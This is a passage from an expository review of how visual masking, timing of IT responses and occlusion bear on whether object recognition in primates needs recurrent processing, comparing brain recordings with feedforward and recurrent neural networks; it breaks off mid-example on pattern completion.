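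When a patterned mask followed the figure at a short SOA, the first layer responded much as before. In the second layer, the response to the figure dropped from 240 to 117 spikes per second and the response to the background rose to about the same level, so the figure-ground signal nearly vanished. A uniform mask left the signal in place, as it does in monkeys. The model therefore reproduces the main result from V1 even though it has no feedback for a mask to interrupt.

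A model with two layers of simulated neurons cannot show that V1 works this way, and Supèr and Romeo acknowledge that removing cortical feedback to V1 weakens its figure-ground signals. But given the model, the loss of these signals under a mask does not prove that feedback was interrupted. The two accounts also predict different responses to the background. In the model, the signal disappears partly because the response to the background increases. If the mask only removed feedback that strengthens the response to the figure, that response should fall while the response to the background stays about the same. Supèr and Romeo point out that nobody had yet tested this in the visual cortex.

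The two accounts also differ on timing. Neurons respond when a target disappears as well as when it appears. In simulations with a mask that surrounded the target, suppression was greatest when the target disappeared just as the mask started or ended, however long the target had lasted. If the mask works by stopping loops, the time since the target appeared should matter more, because it determines how many loops have finished.

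Direct suppression is also hard to explain, because the mask's signals start later and have to catch up with the picture's. Some models solve this with two channels, a fast one that carries the mask's onset and a slow one that carries the picture's details. The picture's first signals could then reach IT before the mask's, while the later signals carrying its details would not. VanRullen found that the earliest correct responses are almost the same with and without a mask, which fits this account as well as it fits interrupted feedback.

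The mask might also compete with the picture in later areas, where both arrive but only one can go on to guide a response or enter awareness. The clearest support comes from common-onset masking, in which the mask appears together with the target and stays on the screen after the target has gone, so its onset does not produce a later wave of activity that could interrupt the target's. According to the review *Visual masking*, the object-substitution model explains this effect. In that model, higher areas send signals back to compare what they have received with the current activity in lower areas, and if only the mask is still there, it replaces the target. This account requires feedback, but here the feedback does harm by confirming the wrong image. The account also suggests that a mask containing a recognisable object should compete more strongly than a meaningless one, and Maguire and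 Howe found that natural scenes were a stronger mask than lines at 80 ms per picture.

Finally, the mask might simply weaken the picture's signal relative to noise. Late responses are often weaker than early ones even without a mask, so a general loss of signal could make them undetectable by EEG while the early ones remained detectable. If so, the pattern of activity that distinguishes a dog from a car should be the same with a mask as without, only weaker. This account does not easily explain a result in *Beyond core object recognition* (Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues, 2019), where a mask impaired the decoding of partly hidden objects but had no significant effect on the decoding of objects in full view. However, the signal from objects in full view may have been strong enough to decode even after the mask weakened it.

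### Masked and unmasked objects in EEG and fMRI

In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in the pattern of activity as well as its strength. They recorded EEG from 31 people and fMRI from 27, four of whom took part in both. Everyone saw the same 24 photographs of everyday objects on natural backgrounds, for 17 ms each. A mask followed 17 or 600 ms after each photograph disappeared, giving an SOA of 34 or 617 ms. The mask was a rapid sequence of 12 textures lasting 200 ms in total, with colours and edges like those of real photographs but no recognisable objects.

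Every trial included a mask, so the overall stimulation stayed the same. Up to 600 ms, the late-mask condition is effectively a no-mask condition. Because the masks were paired with the photographs at random, a decoder could not identify the photograph from the brain's response to the mask.

Images that evoke similar responses in early visual cortex often do so in higher areas too, which makes it hard to tell which area an effect belongs to. Xie and colleagues therefore used earlier fMRI data to choose 24 photographs, from a set of 118, whose similarities in early visual cortex were almost unrelated to their similarities in the higher region. The correlation was 0.002, compared with about 0.21 for a random selection. This makes the regions easier to separate, but the photographs are not a typical sample.

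The early mask made the objects harder to recognise but far from invisible. People in the EEG experiment had to choose which of two photographs they had just seen, and they were right 79% of the time with the early mask and 88% with the late one. In the scanner, they had to notice when a photograph appeared twice in a row, and their d′ was 2.0 with the early mask and 4.5 with the late one.

In both conditions, EEG decoders could distinguish the objects from about 70 ms, and accuracy peaked near 100 and 200 ms. The first peak was similar in both. From 110 to 560 ms, decoding was better with the late mask, and the gap was widest at 230 ms.

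If the photograph first shows up in the EEG at 70 ms, the mask, which came 34 ms later, should show up at about 104 ms. The gap between the two conditions therefore opened at almost the moment the mask's signals arrived. This confirms that the mask leaves the earliest part of the feedforward sweep intact, but the timing would be the same if the mask directly suppressed the feedforward response, or interfered in any other way as soon as it arrived.

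Xie and colleagues then trained decoders on one condition and tested them on the other. From 120 ms onwards, these decoders did much worse than those trained and tested on the same condition, with the largest gap at 200 ms. In the fMRI data, activity in early visual cortex (V1, V2 and V3 together) identified the objects in each condition, but a decoder trained on one condition was not reliably above chance on the other. Decoders transferred only weakly in the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a human region that responds strongly to objects and plays a role similar to that of IT in monkeys.

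Their reply to the signal-to-noise objection rests on this failure to transfer. If the mask only made the pattern fainter, a decoder trained on the clearer late-mask responses should recognise it in the early-mask responses at least about as well as a decoder trained on the early-mask responses themselves. In early visual cortex, the decoder trained on early-mask responses succeeded, but those trained on late-mask responses failed when tested on early-mask ones. A small delay in the masked response is also a poor explanation, since fMRI measures blood flow over several seconds and would hardly register a delay of a few tens of milliseconds.

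So noise alone cannot explain how the mask changes the pattern. It is less certain that the change comes from losing recurrence. The feedforward response itself might develop over time, with coarse information first and fine detail later, and the mask might suppress the later part. The masked and unmasked patterns would then differ, and decoders would fail to transfer between them, even if no feedback were involved. Xie and colleagues rely on the earlier masking studies to infer interrupted recurrence from the changed pattern. They suggest that magnetic stimulation of particular areas, or fMRI fine enough to separate the layers of the cortex, could test this more directly.

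Combining the two kinds of recording indicated that the mask's effect in early visual cortex was strongest at about 100 ms, and that its effect in LOC had two later phases, at about 175 and 300 ms. The effect at 100 ms could reflect loops within early visual cortex or very fast feedback from higher visual areas. The effect at 300 ms could come from regions that complete a partial pattern, or from attention. The fMRI covered only the occipital and temporal lobes, so it could not have detected contributions from frontal or parietal cortex.

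Object patterns also lasted longer with the late mask. A decoder trained at one moment worked over a wider range of other moments, which suggests that the processing that the late mask spares helps keep information about the object stable. This fits the long IT responses that Rolls and Tovée found after unmasked faces.

The EEG differences were concentrated between roughly 4 and 20 cycles per second, a range that other researchers have linked to feedback. This is suggestive evidence of feedback at best, because a brief response to the picture can produce the same pattern without any continuing rhythm.

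### Does a mask make the brain more feedforward?

To find out what kind of information the mask removes, Xie and colleagues compared the brain with AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network and a common baseline. Its first five layers (conv1 to conv5) apply small filters across the image. In the last three (fc6 to fc8), every unit receives input from the entire previous layer, and fc8 outputs a score for each object category. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to increasingly complex features, so the layer that best matches a brain region indicates roughly how complex that region's features are.

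They made the comparison with RSA, and measured the difference between two brain responses by how accurately a decoder could tell them apart. The table shows the best-matching layer in each region, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Region | Mask after 17 ms | Mask after 600 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | conv2 (conv1 to conv4) | conv2 (conv1 to conv3) |
| LOC | conv4 (conv4 to fc8) | fc8 (fc8 only) |

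The best-matching layer stayed the same in early visual cortex, but in LOC it moved from the middle of the network to the end. This shift was statistically significant and moderate in size (p = 0.039, 0.56 standard deviations). LOC also matched layers 4 to 8 better with the late mask than with the early one, and fc8 improved most. In the EEG, the late mask improved the match to the middle and deep layers mostly between about 300 and 500 ms. ResNet50, a much deeper feedforward network, gave broadly the same results.

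Evidence from V1 and from human EEG gives reasonable support to the claim that a mask makes the brain more feedforward, if this means that fewer loops contribute to the response. The claim could also mean that the response becomes more like the output of a feedforward network, but the opposite happened in LOC. The response there best matched the deepest layer of a feedforward network when it had plenty of time for recurrence, and was closer to the middle layers when a mask cut it short.

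One explanation is that extra layers in the network play partly the same role as extra processing time in the brain. AlexNet can compute more complex features only with more layers, whereas a brain with fewer stages might reach similar features by sending signals through the same circuits several times. A match with fc8 would then mean that LOC had done more processing, with or without recurrence. RSA can't show whether recurrence was involved, because it compares representations and not the steps that produced them. Xie and colleagues use AlexNet only to measure how complex features are, and say that modelling the recurrence itself would take a recurrent network. They also cannot tell whether the extra time adds new complex features to LOC or only strengthens those already present after the first sweep.

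Noise could account for part of the shift, though it cannot explain why the decoders failed to transfer. If fc8, the last layer, were the true best match in both conditions, errors in estimating the best layer could only move the estimate earlier, so the weaker early-mask responses would tend to give an earlier layer on average. The wide confidence interval for the early mask, which extends to fc8, is consistent with this. However, LOC also matched the first two layers of AlexNet with the early mask but not with the late one, and noise should not create a match. The tests looked only for layers that matched better with the late mask, so they could not establish that this difference between the conditions was reliable.

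If the shift is real, it matters which layer a researcher compares with a masked brain. For LOC after a mask at an SOA of 34 ms, conv4 was a better match than the deepest layer. Someone who thinks of a masked response as one complete feedforward pass would naturally choose the deepest layer, because AlexNet's pass ends there. Either the brain's first pass reaches only the equivalent of about the middle of AlexNet, or the mask damages the complex features that the first pass would otherwise deliver.

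## Early and late neural responses to the same image

Masks and rapid series limit recurrence by changing what the animal sees, so they may damage the feedforward signal as well. Researchers can avoid this by showing the picture normally and comparing different parts of the response. Recurrent signals have had little time to affect the first spikes in IT, but much more time to affect spikes 50 or 100 ms later. If recurrence matters for recognition, some objects should become identifiable from IT activity only in the later part of the response, and feedforward networks should predict that part less well than the early part. In 2019, Kohitij Kar, James DiCarlo and colleagues tested both predictions in macaques.

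### Pictures that a network gets wrong

Kar and colleagues used a feedforward network's errors to find pictures whose recognition might depend on recurrence, rather than deciding in advance which features, such as clutter or blur, would matter. They began with 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object: bears, elephants, faces, apples, cars, dogs, chairs, planes, birds and zebras. Of these, 1,120 were computer-generated grey images of an object on an unrelated background, and the object's size, position and angle varied. The other 200 were colour photographs. Some pictures contained blurred, deformed, partly hidden or incomplete objects.

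The task was the one with the bear and the dog, with each picture shown for 100 ms without a mask. Two monkeys did it while electrodes recorded from their brains, and 88 people did a version online. For each picture, Kar and colleagues combined the results for all nine possible wrong answers into a single d′. They calculated the same measure for AlexNet, using linear decoders on fc7, the layer just before the output. They trained the decoders on some of the pictures and tested them on the rest.

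The researchers called a picture a challenge image if the monkeys' d′ for it was at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet's, and a control image if the two values were within 0.4 of each other. This gave 266 challenge images and 149 control images, and left 905 pictures in neither group. When they compared solution times, they also balanced the groups for the monkeys' accuracy, so the challenge images were hard for AlexNet but not unusually hard for the monkeys. The researchers could see no single feature that separated the groups. People took 25 ms longer on average to respond to challenge images than to control images, and monkeys took 12 ms longer.

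### When IT activity identifies the object

Kar and colleagues recorded from 424 sites in IT. They split the response to each picture into 10 ms bins, counted the spikes at each site in each bin, and trained separate linear decoders for each bin to identify the object from these counts. A picture's object solution time is how long after its onset the decoders become as accurate as the monkeys were on that picture. For example, if the monkeys' d′ was 2 for a picture of a bear, the picture's solution time is when the decoders' d′ reaches 2, within the margin of error.

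The decoders reached this level for about 91% of challenge images and 97% of control images. The median solution time was 145 ms for challenge images and 115 ms for control images. So decoders can use IT activity to identify most of the objects that AlexNet gets wrong, but about 30 ms later than objects in control images.

IT neurons began responding to challenge and control images at almost exactly the same time, and V4 neurons showed no significant difference either. This suggests that the delay did not start earlier in the visual system, for example with a slower response in the retina to challenge images. The time an image took to produce a response in IT also did not predict its solution time. Some challenge images produced unusually early responses but had solution times of about 200 ms. At around 150 ms, IT neurons fired 17% more for challenge images than for control images, which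 might reflect extra input from recurrent circuits.

Simple visual differences did not explain the delay. Kar and colleagues adjusted 118 pictures from each group to have similar brightness, contrast and amounts of fine and coarse detail. When they repeated the recordings, the delay was still about 24 ms. In the original pictures, the delay stayed close to 30 ms at different levels of clutter, blur, contrast and object size.

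The delay also appeared without the task. It was about 28 ms when the monkeys only looked at a dot while pictures appeared for 100 ms each, with 100 ms blanks between them. In a smaller set of earlier recordings, from two monkeys who had never learned the task, it was about 34 ms. The delay therefore doesn't depend on preparing a choice or on training, but it could still come from feedback if pictures trigger it automatically.

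### How well networks predict each part of the response

Kar and colleagues then used fc7 to predict the response of each IT site, fitting new weights for every time bin. AlexNet explained 44% of the explainable variance between 90 and 110 ms, but less than 20% from about 150 ms onward. Noisier late responses are unlikely to account for this drop, because the measure corrects for reliability and the late responses remained fairly reliable.

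Deeper feedforward networks did somewhat better. For images with late solution times, four networks with more than 20 layers explained an average of 5.8 percentage points more variance than three networks with eight layers. By the same criterion, each of the deeper networks had between 81 and 121 challenge images, compared with 266 for AlexNet. The deeper networks' challenge images had even later solution times in IT than AlexNet's.

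CORnet, a network with loops, also predicted late responses better than the eight-layer networks. Its four stages, named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, each process their own output repeatedly. The order of these passes roughly matched the order of events in the brain. The first passes through the IT stage best predicted the response at 70 to 100 ms, and later passes, especially the fourth, best predicted the response at 170 to 200 ms.

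Extra layers can perform the same computations as loops, so the gains from deeper networks fit the idea that the brain reuses a smaller number of stages. But for the same reason, a network's success in predicting late responses can't establish whether loops produced them.

### Masking the same pictures

Kar and colleagues also showed the monkeys the pictures followed immediately by a mask, a scrambled pattern that lasted 500 ms. If challenge images need the later processing that a mask may interrupt, a mask should affect them more than control images at short exposures but not at long ones. The table shows how much higher the monkeys' d′ was for control images than for challenge images. It also gives a rough estimate of when the mask's first signals reached IT, assuming they took 70 to 100 ms.

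| Exposure before the mask | Mask reaches IT (estimate) | Advantage of control images (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| 34 ms | 104–134 ms | 0.50 |
| 67 ms | 137–167 ms | 0.81 |
| 100 ms | 170–200 ms | 0.33 |
| 167 ms | 237–267 ms | 0.40 |
| 267 ms | 337–367 ms | −0.02 |

(The text of the study gives the fourth exposure as 167 ms, but its figure gives 134 ms.)

As predicted, the difference was statistically significant at every exposure except 267 ms. It was largest at 67 ms, an exposure at which the mask would reach IT around the time a typical challenge image is solved. At 34 ms, the mask may have made both groups of images so difficult that the difference between them was smaller.

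The results at 100 and 167 ms are harder to explain. By the time these masks reached IT, its activity was already enough to identify the object in most challenge images, so a mask that only stopped loops from reaching a solution should have had little effect. Perhaps the monkeys can use a solution only if it lasts for a while, as Kovács and colleagues' recordings of responses to masked shapes also suggested. If so, a mask could affect challenge images more because their solutions start later and have less time before the mask arrives, whatever process produces them.

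### Does a late solution require recurrence?

Each decoder used only the spikes from its own 10 ms bin, so the delay for challenge images cannot be explained by evidence adding up more slowly over time. The activity itself must have become more informative. Kar and colleagues also found a delay of about 20 ms for challenge images in both the fastest quarter of IT sites and the slowest, so late-responding neurons were not its only source.

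A feedforward response could still become more informative if some details of the picture travel up the ventral stream more slowly than others. IT neurons would start firing at the same time for both groups of images, but the details that identify the object in a challenge image would arrive later. Equalising the images makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two pictures can have the same total amount of fine detail even if that detail is needed to recognise the object in only one of them.

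Kar and colleagues selected the pictures using AlexNet's errors. These errors show that a picture needs some computation that AlexNet doesn't perform, but that computation need not involve loops. The performance gap between AlexNet and the monkeys predicted solution times better than object size, clutter or any other measured image property. However, the correlation was only 0.44, so many pictures with a large gap had early solutions and many with a small gap had late ones.

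Selecting images this way also makes part of the drop in explained variance unavoidable. For a challenge image, a linear decoder can recover the object's identity from IT by about 145 ms but not from fc7, so a weighted sum of fc7 units is likely to miss some of what IT represents by then.

The main curve of explained variance is also based on different images at different times. For each time bin, Kar and colleagues included only the images whose solution times had not yet passed. Control images mostly dropped out early, so challenge images made up a growing share of the later bins. The curve would therefore have fallen even if AlexNet had predicted the response to each image equally well throughout.

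A supplementary analysis deals with much of this objection. Kar and colleagues kept the groups of challenge and control images fixed and measured explained variance in each from 90 to 190 ms. It fell in both groups, and after 130 ms it was significantly lower for challenge images than for control images. The selection of difficult images cannot easily explain the fall for control images, because AlexNet identifies the objects in them about as well as the monkeys do. A changing set of images cannot easily explain it either, because the groups were fixed.

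There is therefore strong evidence that IT responses change in a way that AlexNet doesn't capture, and that some of this change helps monkeys recognise objects. The evidence that recurrence causes the change is less direct. Kar and colleagues estimated that 30 ms is enough for at least two more processing stages. The extra processing could take place in loops within IT, between IT and earlier areas, through deeper parts of the brain, or between IT and areas beyond it, such as the prefrontal cortex.

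### Inactivating the prefrontal cortex

Kar and DiCarlo (2021), in *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Needed*, tested one of these routes directly. The ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area on the lower side of the frontal lobe, exchanges signals with IT. They inactivated parts of this area with a drug and recorded from IT while monkeys identified objects.

When the prefrontal area was inactive, IT activity later than 150 ms after image onset carried less information about the objects. The monkeys also made more errors on pictures with late solution times. Their IT activity and choices became more like those of feedforward models.

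This is better evidence for recurrence than the delay alone, because the pictures and exposures stayed the same and only the state of the brain changed. The prefrontal cortex lies beyond IT in the visual pathway, so inactivating it can change IT activity only if signals normally travel back from it, directly or through other areas. These signals might reflect attention or motivation rather than carry information specific to the object. A general loss of attention could also affect difficult pictures most, but it would have to spare the early IT response to produce the same pattern.

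The prefrontal route also seems too slow to explain every late solution. The median solution time for challenge images was 145 ms, so about half were solved before the period in which Kar and DiCarlo found the damage. If the prefrontal influence begins at about 150 ms, something faster must produce the delay for those images, such as loops within IT or between IT and V4.

In a conference presentation, *Evidence that Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Is Not a Readout*, Wehrheim and Kar (2026) propose that the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex refines IT's representation of harder images. They argue against the expectation that it mainly uses IT's output to make a choice.

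### Two phases within one sweep

In the experiments so far, "early" usually means the first few tens of milliseconds of the IT response, on the assumption that this is a single feedforward sweep. In *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) studied how activity passes from V4 to IT during this time. Two macaques viewed 1,000 photographs, ten from each of 100 categories, for 250 ms each, while electrode arrays recorded from V1, V4 and IT simultaneously. The main analyses used local field potentials, which are voltage changes that reflect the combined activity of many cells near an electrode.

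Activity in V4 and IT resembles each area's own recent past, so simply correlating the two areas would be misleading. Anthes and colleagues instead built two linear models for each pair of times. One predicted IT activity from slightly earlier activity at the same IT electrodes, and the other also used V4 activity from that earlier time. If adding V4 improves the prediction, V4 contains information about upcoming IT activity that IT doesn't yet contain.

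V4 activity improved predictions of IT activity in two main periods. If the sweep were one transfer of information, there should be only one such period. V4 activity at 46 ms helped predict IT activity at 74 ms, and V4 activity at about 80 ms helped predict IT activity at about 120 ms. The predictions in the two periods also relied on different combinations of V4 electrodes.

The IT activity predicted from V4 also changed. Anthes and colleagues used RSA to compare it with ResNet18, an 18-layer feedforward network. Predictions from the early phase best matched the network's early layers, and predictions from the late phase best matched its later ones, so the information became more complex. The early model contributed uniquely to explaining actual IT activity mainly between 56 and 96 ms, and the late model between 106 and 152 ms.

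Feedback from IT is unlikely to have caused the second phase in V4. The early signal took 28 ms to travel from V4 to IT, arriving at 74 ms. At the same speed, feedback would reach V4 at about 102 ms, but the V4 activity that predicted the late phase was already present at 80 ms. Loops within V4, or between V4 and earlier areas, would have had more time, as would a slower feedforward pathway carrying more complex information. Anthes and colleagues note that their models are correlational, so the models don't establish whether V4 activity caused the later activity in IT.

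Whatever causes it, the second phase makes it harder to treat all activity before about 150 ms as one feedforward pass. The 70 to 170 ms recording window that Cadieu and colleagues used includes both phases and the median solution times for control and challenge images.

### What the 70 to 170 ms average hides

Suppose an IT neuron fires six spikes between 70 and 120 ms and two between 120 and 170 ms when a monkey sees a dog. For a car, it fires two and then six. Both images produce eight spikes in 100 ms, so the average over the whole window is the same, but the timing separates them. A decoder that gives early spikes a weight of +1 and late spikes a weight of −1 would get +4 for the dog and −4 for the car.

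The same applies to a whole population. Let x(t) be the list of firing rates across all sites in time bin t, and w the decoder's weights. If there are T bins, a linear decoder working on the average computes

w · average = (1/T) × [w · x(1) + w · x(2) + … + w · x(T)]

A decoder that receives the neural response averaged over time bins must use the same weights for every bin, while one that receives each bin separately can use different weights, w(1), w(2) and so on. Averaging reduces noise and loses nothing important if the pattern that identifies an object stays the same. But in IT the pattern changes. Kar and colleagues found that decoders trained on activity at 110 to 120 ms lost more than half their accuracy when tested on activity after 140 ms.

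To estimate how much information is lost, Anthes and colleagues used the IT response to a single presentation to try to identify which of the 100 categories a picture belonged to. Guessing would be right 1% of the time. They compared linear decoders with a small recurrent network that received the activity bin by bin. The table gives the results for one monkey, and the other showed the same pattern.

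| Decoder | Activity it received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Best single 10 ms bin | 23.5% |
| Linear | Average from 70 to 170 ms | 24.6% |
| Recurrent | The same average, repeated 20 times | 25.4% |
| Recurrent | 20 bins from 50 to 240 ms, in random order during training | 30% |
| Recurrent | The same 20 bins in their real order | 42.5% |

The recurrent decoder was hardly better than the linear one when both received the average, so its greater complexity does not explain the gain from the full time course. Scrambling the order of the time bins during training also lowered accuracy from 42.5% to 30%, so information about when each pattern occurred helps considerably. The decoder that received the full time course was again the most accurate when the decoders used spiking activity instead of field potentials.

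Part of the gain could come from the longer recording window. The average covers 100 ms, but the time course covers nearly twice as long and extends to 240 ms, when the category might be clearer. The decoder with scrambled bins received the same extra activity and reached only 30%, which suggests that more data alone adds little. But late activity may help only a decoder that has information about when it occurred. Limiting the recurrent decoder to the bins between 70 and 170 ms would show how much accuracy is lost by averaging over that window.

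These results also show that the time course contains information, but not that the brain uses it. To use it, a downstream area would have to respond differently to early and late spikes, which its own recurrent circuits might let it do.

The average can also hide a change in what individual neurons prefer. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, generated images with two networks, one that made texture-like patterns and one that made realistic objects. They showed each image to macaques for 100 ms and measured a site's average firing rate from 50 to 200 ms. An algorithm then altered the images over many rounds to maximize that rate.

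In posterior IT, the best textures and the best objects produced almost the same average firing rate. When both searches succeeded, both rates were 82% of each site's maximum. From the average alone, these sites would seem to have no preference, but the textures produced more firing between 50 and 90 ms, and the objects produced more from 110 ms onwards. In V4, textures produced more firing until about 110 ms, after which the difference disappeared without reversing. Wang and Ponce caution that the two generators differ in several ways, so they can't say exactly which features matter.

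Averaging causes a similar problem when researchers compare a network with IT. They can't tell from a single score for the whole window that AlexNet predicts the early response much better than the late one. Two networks could also have the same score even if one matches the first half of the window well and the other matches the second. The effect is especially strong for challenge images. Their median solution time is 145 ms, by which point three-quarters of the window has passed, so the average mostly reflects activity from before IT identifies the object.

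### Responses after the first 200 ms

Later brain activity may differ from a network's for reasons other than recurrence. In *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain*, Rong, Gifford and colleagues (2025) analysed EEG recordings from ten people who had viewed more than 16,000 photographs of objects. They predicted the EEG responses from CORnet-S, a recurrent vision network closely related to CORnet, and from a language model. The language model converted descriptions of the photographs, written by another AI model, into lists of numbers.

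Predictions from the vision network were most accurate at 110 ms. Adding the language model improved them starting at about 160 ms, with the greatest improvement at 365 ms. The language model's contribution began at 300 ms by a stricter measure of what only it could explain. Descriptions randomly assigned to the wrong pictures did not help, so the gain depended on what the descriptions meant. Nouns and adjectives improved predictions, but verbs did not.

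This doesn't mean that people were silently describing the pictures. The descriptions included information that a network trained to name objects may not represent well, such as the setting and an object's parts and material. Rong and colleagues found the same pattern with AlexNet and ResNet-50, so a vision network with loops had no special advantage here. Some of the late mismatch between networks and brains may come from what the networks learn, and more processing steps would not necessarily remove it. But EEG picks up activity from much of the brain, so these results can't show how much of this information is in IT.

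Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026), in *Better, But Not Sufficient*, tested predictions of even later activity in IT itself. They recorded from 131 sites while two macaques watched 300 ms natural videos. They compared the responses with feedforward networks that processed each frame separately, recurrent networks, and networks trained on video.

Feedforward networks predicted IT activity fairly well between about 90 and 180 ms, but much less well between 480 and 570 ms. Video networks did slightly better than the others in the late period. Recurrent networks did about as well as feedforward ones, whereas CORnet improved predictions of late responses in Kar and colleagues' experiment. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because that experiment used still pictures and ended at 250 ms.

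The late period also began 180 ms after the video had ended. If the disappearance of the last frame took about 100 ms to affect IT, neurons there had received no new input from the video for about 80 ms when this period began. Their activity might have reflected a lasting trace of what the monkeys had seen, a response to the disappearance, or both. A model that only processes frames has no equivalent of either, so its poor predictions for this period are weak evidence about the processing of a picture during its first 200 ms.

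The models also failed to capture part of how IT represents motion. Dunnhofer and colleagues trained decoders to identify the direction in which an object moved in the natural videos, using either late IT activity or the networks' late features. They then tested the same decoders on videos in which random dots followed the original motion, without the object's shape or texture. The decoders still worked with IT activity but performed at chance with every kind of network. Even the networks trained on video had apparently linked motion to the moving object's appearance, whereas IT activity also represented motion separately from appearance.

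## Occluded objects and what recurrence may compute

The challenge images in Kar and colleagues' experiment had late solutions but shared no single feature, so it is hard to tell from them what the extra processing does. Occlusion, in which one object partly hides another, is more informative because the experimenter knows which part of the object is hidden and what covers it.

### Why hidden objects are a good test

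A partly hidden object is hard to recognise for two reasons. Its visible parts may fit several objects, since four legs below a hedge could belong to a dog or a table. The object in front, called the occluder, also adds edges, colours and textures that a viewer or a network may mistake for part of the hidden object.

King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, separated these effects by drawing the same stripes, in different colours, over photographs of 80 objects. People saw a picture for 150 ms, then a mask, then an unstriped picture, and said whether both pictures showed the same kind of object. They were right 93.0% of the time without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes and 85.5% with stripes in a colour taken from the background. Older convolutional networks such as AlexNet, which apply small filters across the image,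 instead did worst with black stripes. The stripes hid the same parts of the object whatever their colour, so the differences between colours must come from what the stripes added to the image.

An occluder can also make an object easier to recognise. *Mid-level Priming by Completion vs. Mosaic Solutions* describes the Bregman–Kanizsa effect, in which scattered fragments become recognisable letters once the viewer can see the shape that covers the rest. Earlier experiments with letters and outlines gave conflicting results on whether an occluder helps, so Johnson and Olshausen (2005) tested photographs in *The recognition of partially visible natural objects in the presence and absence*. In one version of each picture, solid ovals covered parts of the object. In the other, the same parts were missing but the ovals lay behind the object, so they could not account for the gaps. People recognised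 the objects better when the ovals covered the missing parts, even when a mask followed after only 40 ms. In separate EEG experiments with longer exposures, responses to the two versions began to differ at about 130 ms.

### Partly visible objects under a mask

Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues tested whether people need more processing time when much of an object is missing (*Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, 2018). They showed 21 people pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles for 25 to 150 ms. In most of the pictures, only randomly chosen parts of the object were visible. A grey screen or a noise mask immediately followed each picture, so the SOA in masked trials equalled the exposure time.

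Without a mask, people named the category correctly 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible, and 59% of the time when only about 10% was. Chance accuracy was 20%. A mask severely reduced accuracy for partial objects at SOAs of up to 100 ms, but it affected accuracy for whole objects only at the shortest SOAs. Tang and colleagues found that masking had similar effects when a black surface hid parts of the objects and when the objects were unfamiliar shapes.

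Despite this difference between whole and partial objects, both may need the processing that a mask interrupts. People were almost perfect with whole objects, so a mask could remove much of the evidence without causing many errors. For example, in a task with two equally likely answers, a mask that lowers d′ by 1 reduces an unbiased viewer's accuracy from 98% to 93% if d′ was 4, but from 84% to 69% if d′ was 2.

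Tang and colleagues also used recordings from electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy, who had viewed similar pictures for 150 ms without a mask. At one electrode in the ventral stream, the response to a whole object peaked before 200 ms, while responses to partial versions of it peaked between 206 and 248 ms. Another 33 people saw the same partial pictures with masks. Masking tended to impair recognition more for pictures with later neural responses, even after allowing for the pictures' overall difficulty. The correlation was 0.37, so differences in latency accounted for only about 14% of the variation in the effect of masking. But the latencies came from single presentations at two electrodes, and noise in such measurements lowers a correlation.

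Rajaei and colleagues used MEG to measure the effects of occlusion and masking in the same 15 people. In each trial, participants saw a camel, deer, car or motorcycle for 34 ms, with black circles covering none, 60% or 80% of the object. Pictures of fully visible objects also contained circles, placed so that they didn't cover the object. In half the trials, a mask appeared 51 ms after the picture's onset.

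| | Fully visible | 60% covered |
|---|---|---|
| Objects first distinguishable, no mask | 79 ms | 123 ms |
| Objects most distinguishable, no mask | 139 ms | 199 ms |
| Effect of the mask on decoding | None significant | Lower from 185 to 237 ms |
| Effect of the mask on people's accuracy | None significant | Lower |

The mask removed the late peak for covered objects, and decoding in those trials never rose reliably above chance. With 80% of the object covered, decoding failed even without a mask, although people could still name the objects better than chance in a separate task. So failed MEG decoding doesn't show that the brain has no information about an object.

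### Delay, weak evidence and recurrence

Both studies attribute the delay for partly visible objects to recurrence, but a weaker signal could cause some of it. Suppose the signal that distinguishes a camel from a car begins at 60 ms whether or not circles cover part of the object, but grows a third as fast when they do. If a decoder detects the stronger signal at 79 ms, 19 ms after it begins, it will detect the weaker one 57 ms after it begins, at 117 ms. This is close to the 123 ms that Rajaei and colleagues observed, although the example involves no delay in the signal's onset and no recurrence.

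The later peak is harder to explain this way, because a weaker copy of the same response should peak at the same time. Rajaei and colleagues also trained decoders on fully visible objects and tested them on covered ones, and vice versa. If occlusion only weakened the signal, decoders trained on visible objects should transfer better than those trained on covered ones. They found no such asymmetry. Decoders tended to work best when one response was shifted in time relative to the other. About two-thirds of the successful combinations of training and test times were shifted in the direction that a delay predicts.

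So the response to a covered object probably does develop later, but possibly because neurons need longer to add up weak evidence. Each decoder used activity from a single moment, so the adding up would have to happen in the brain. Neurons could do some of it without receiving feedback, as long as signals about the picture kept arriving. Once those signals fade, something has to hold the evidence, possibly loops between neighbouring neurons. Accumulation and recurrence may therefore be two descriptions of the same process, and a mask can't easily separate them because it interrupts both.

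Rajaei and colleagues favour loops within visual areas over long feedback from the frontal lobe. For covered objects, decoders trained at around 200 ms also worked at neighbouring times, which suggests that the same pattern of activity persisted. The strongest signals also stayed near the same sensors. They allow that long feedback may matter for more complicated pictures, such as objects on natural backgrounds.

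### Pattern completion and explaining away

Even if recurrence causes the delay, the delay doesn't show what the loops compute. Two proposed computations are pattern completion, which fills in missing features from stored objects, and explaining away, which uses an estimate of the occluder to discount its effects.

Suppose a system describes objects by three features: fur, a tail and wheels. A feature is 1 if present, −1 if absent and 0 if unknown. The system stores a dog as (1, 1, −1) and a car as (−1, −1, 1). To compare a picture with a stored object, it multiplies their values for each feature and adds up the results.

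| Picture | Fur | Tail | Wheels | Match with dog | Match with car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with only its fur visible | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Dog behind a bicycle, with the bicycle's effects included | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| The same picture after discounting the bicycle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Pattern completion works as follows when only the fur is visible:

1. The system compares the picture with both stored objects. The match is 1 for the dog and −1 for the car.
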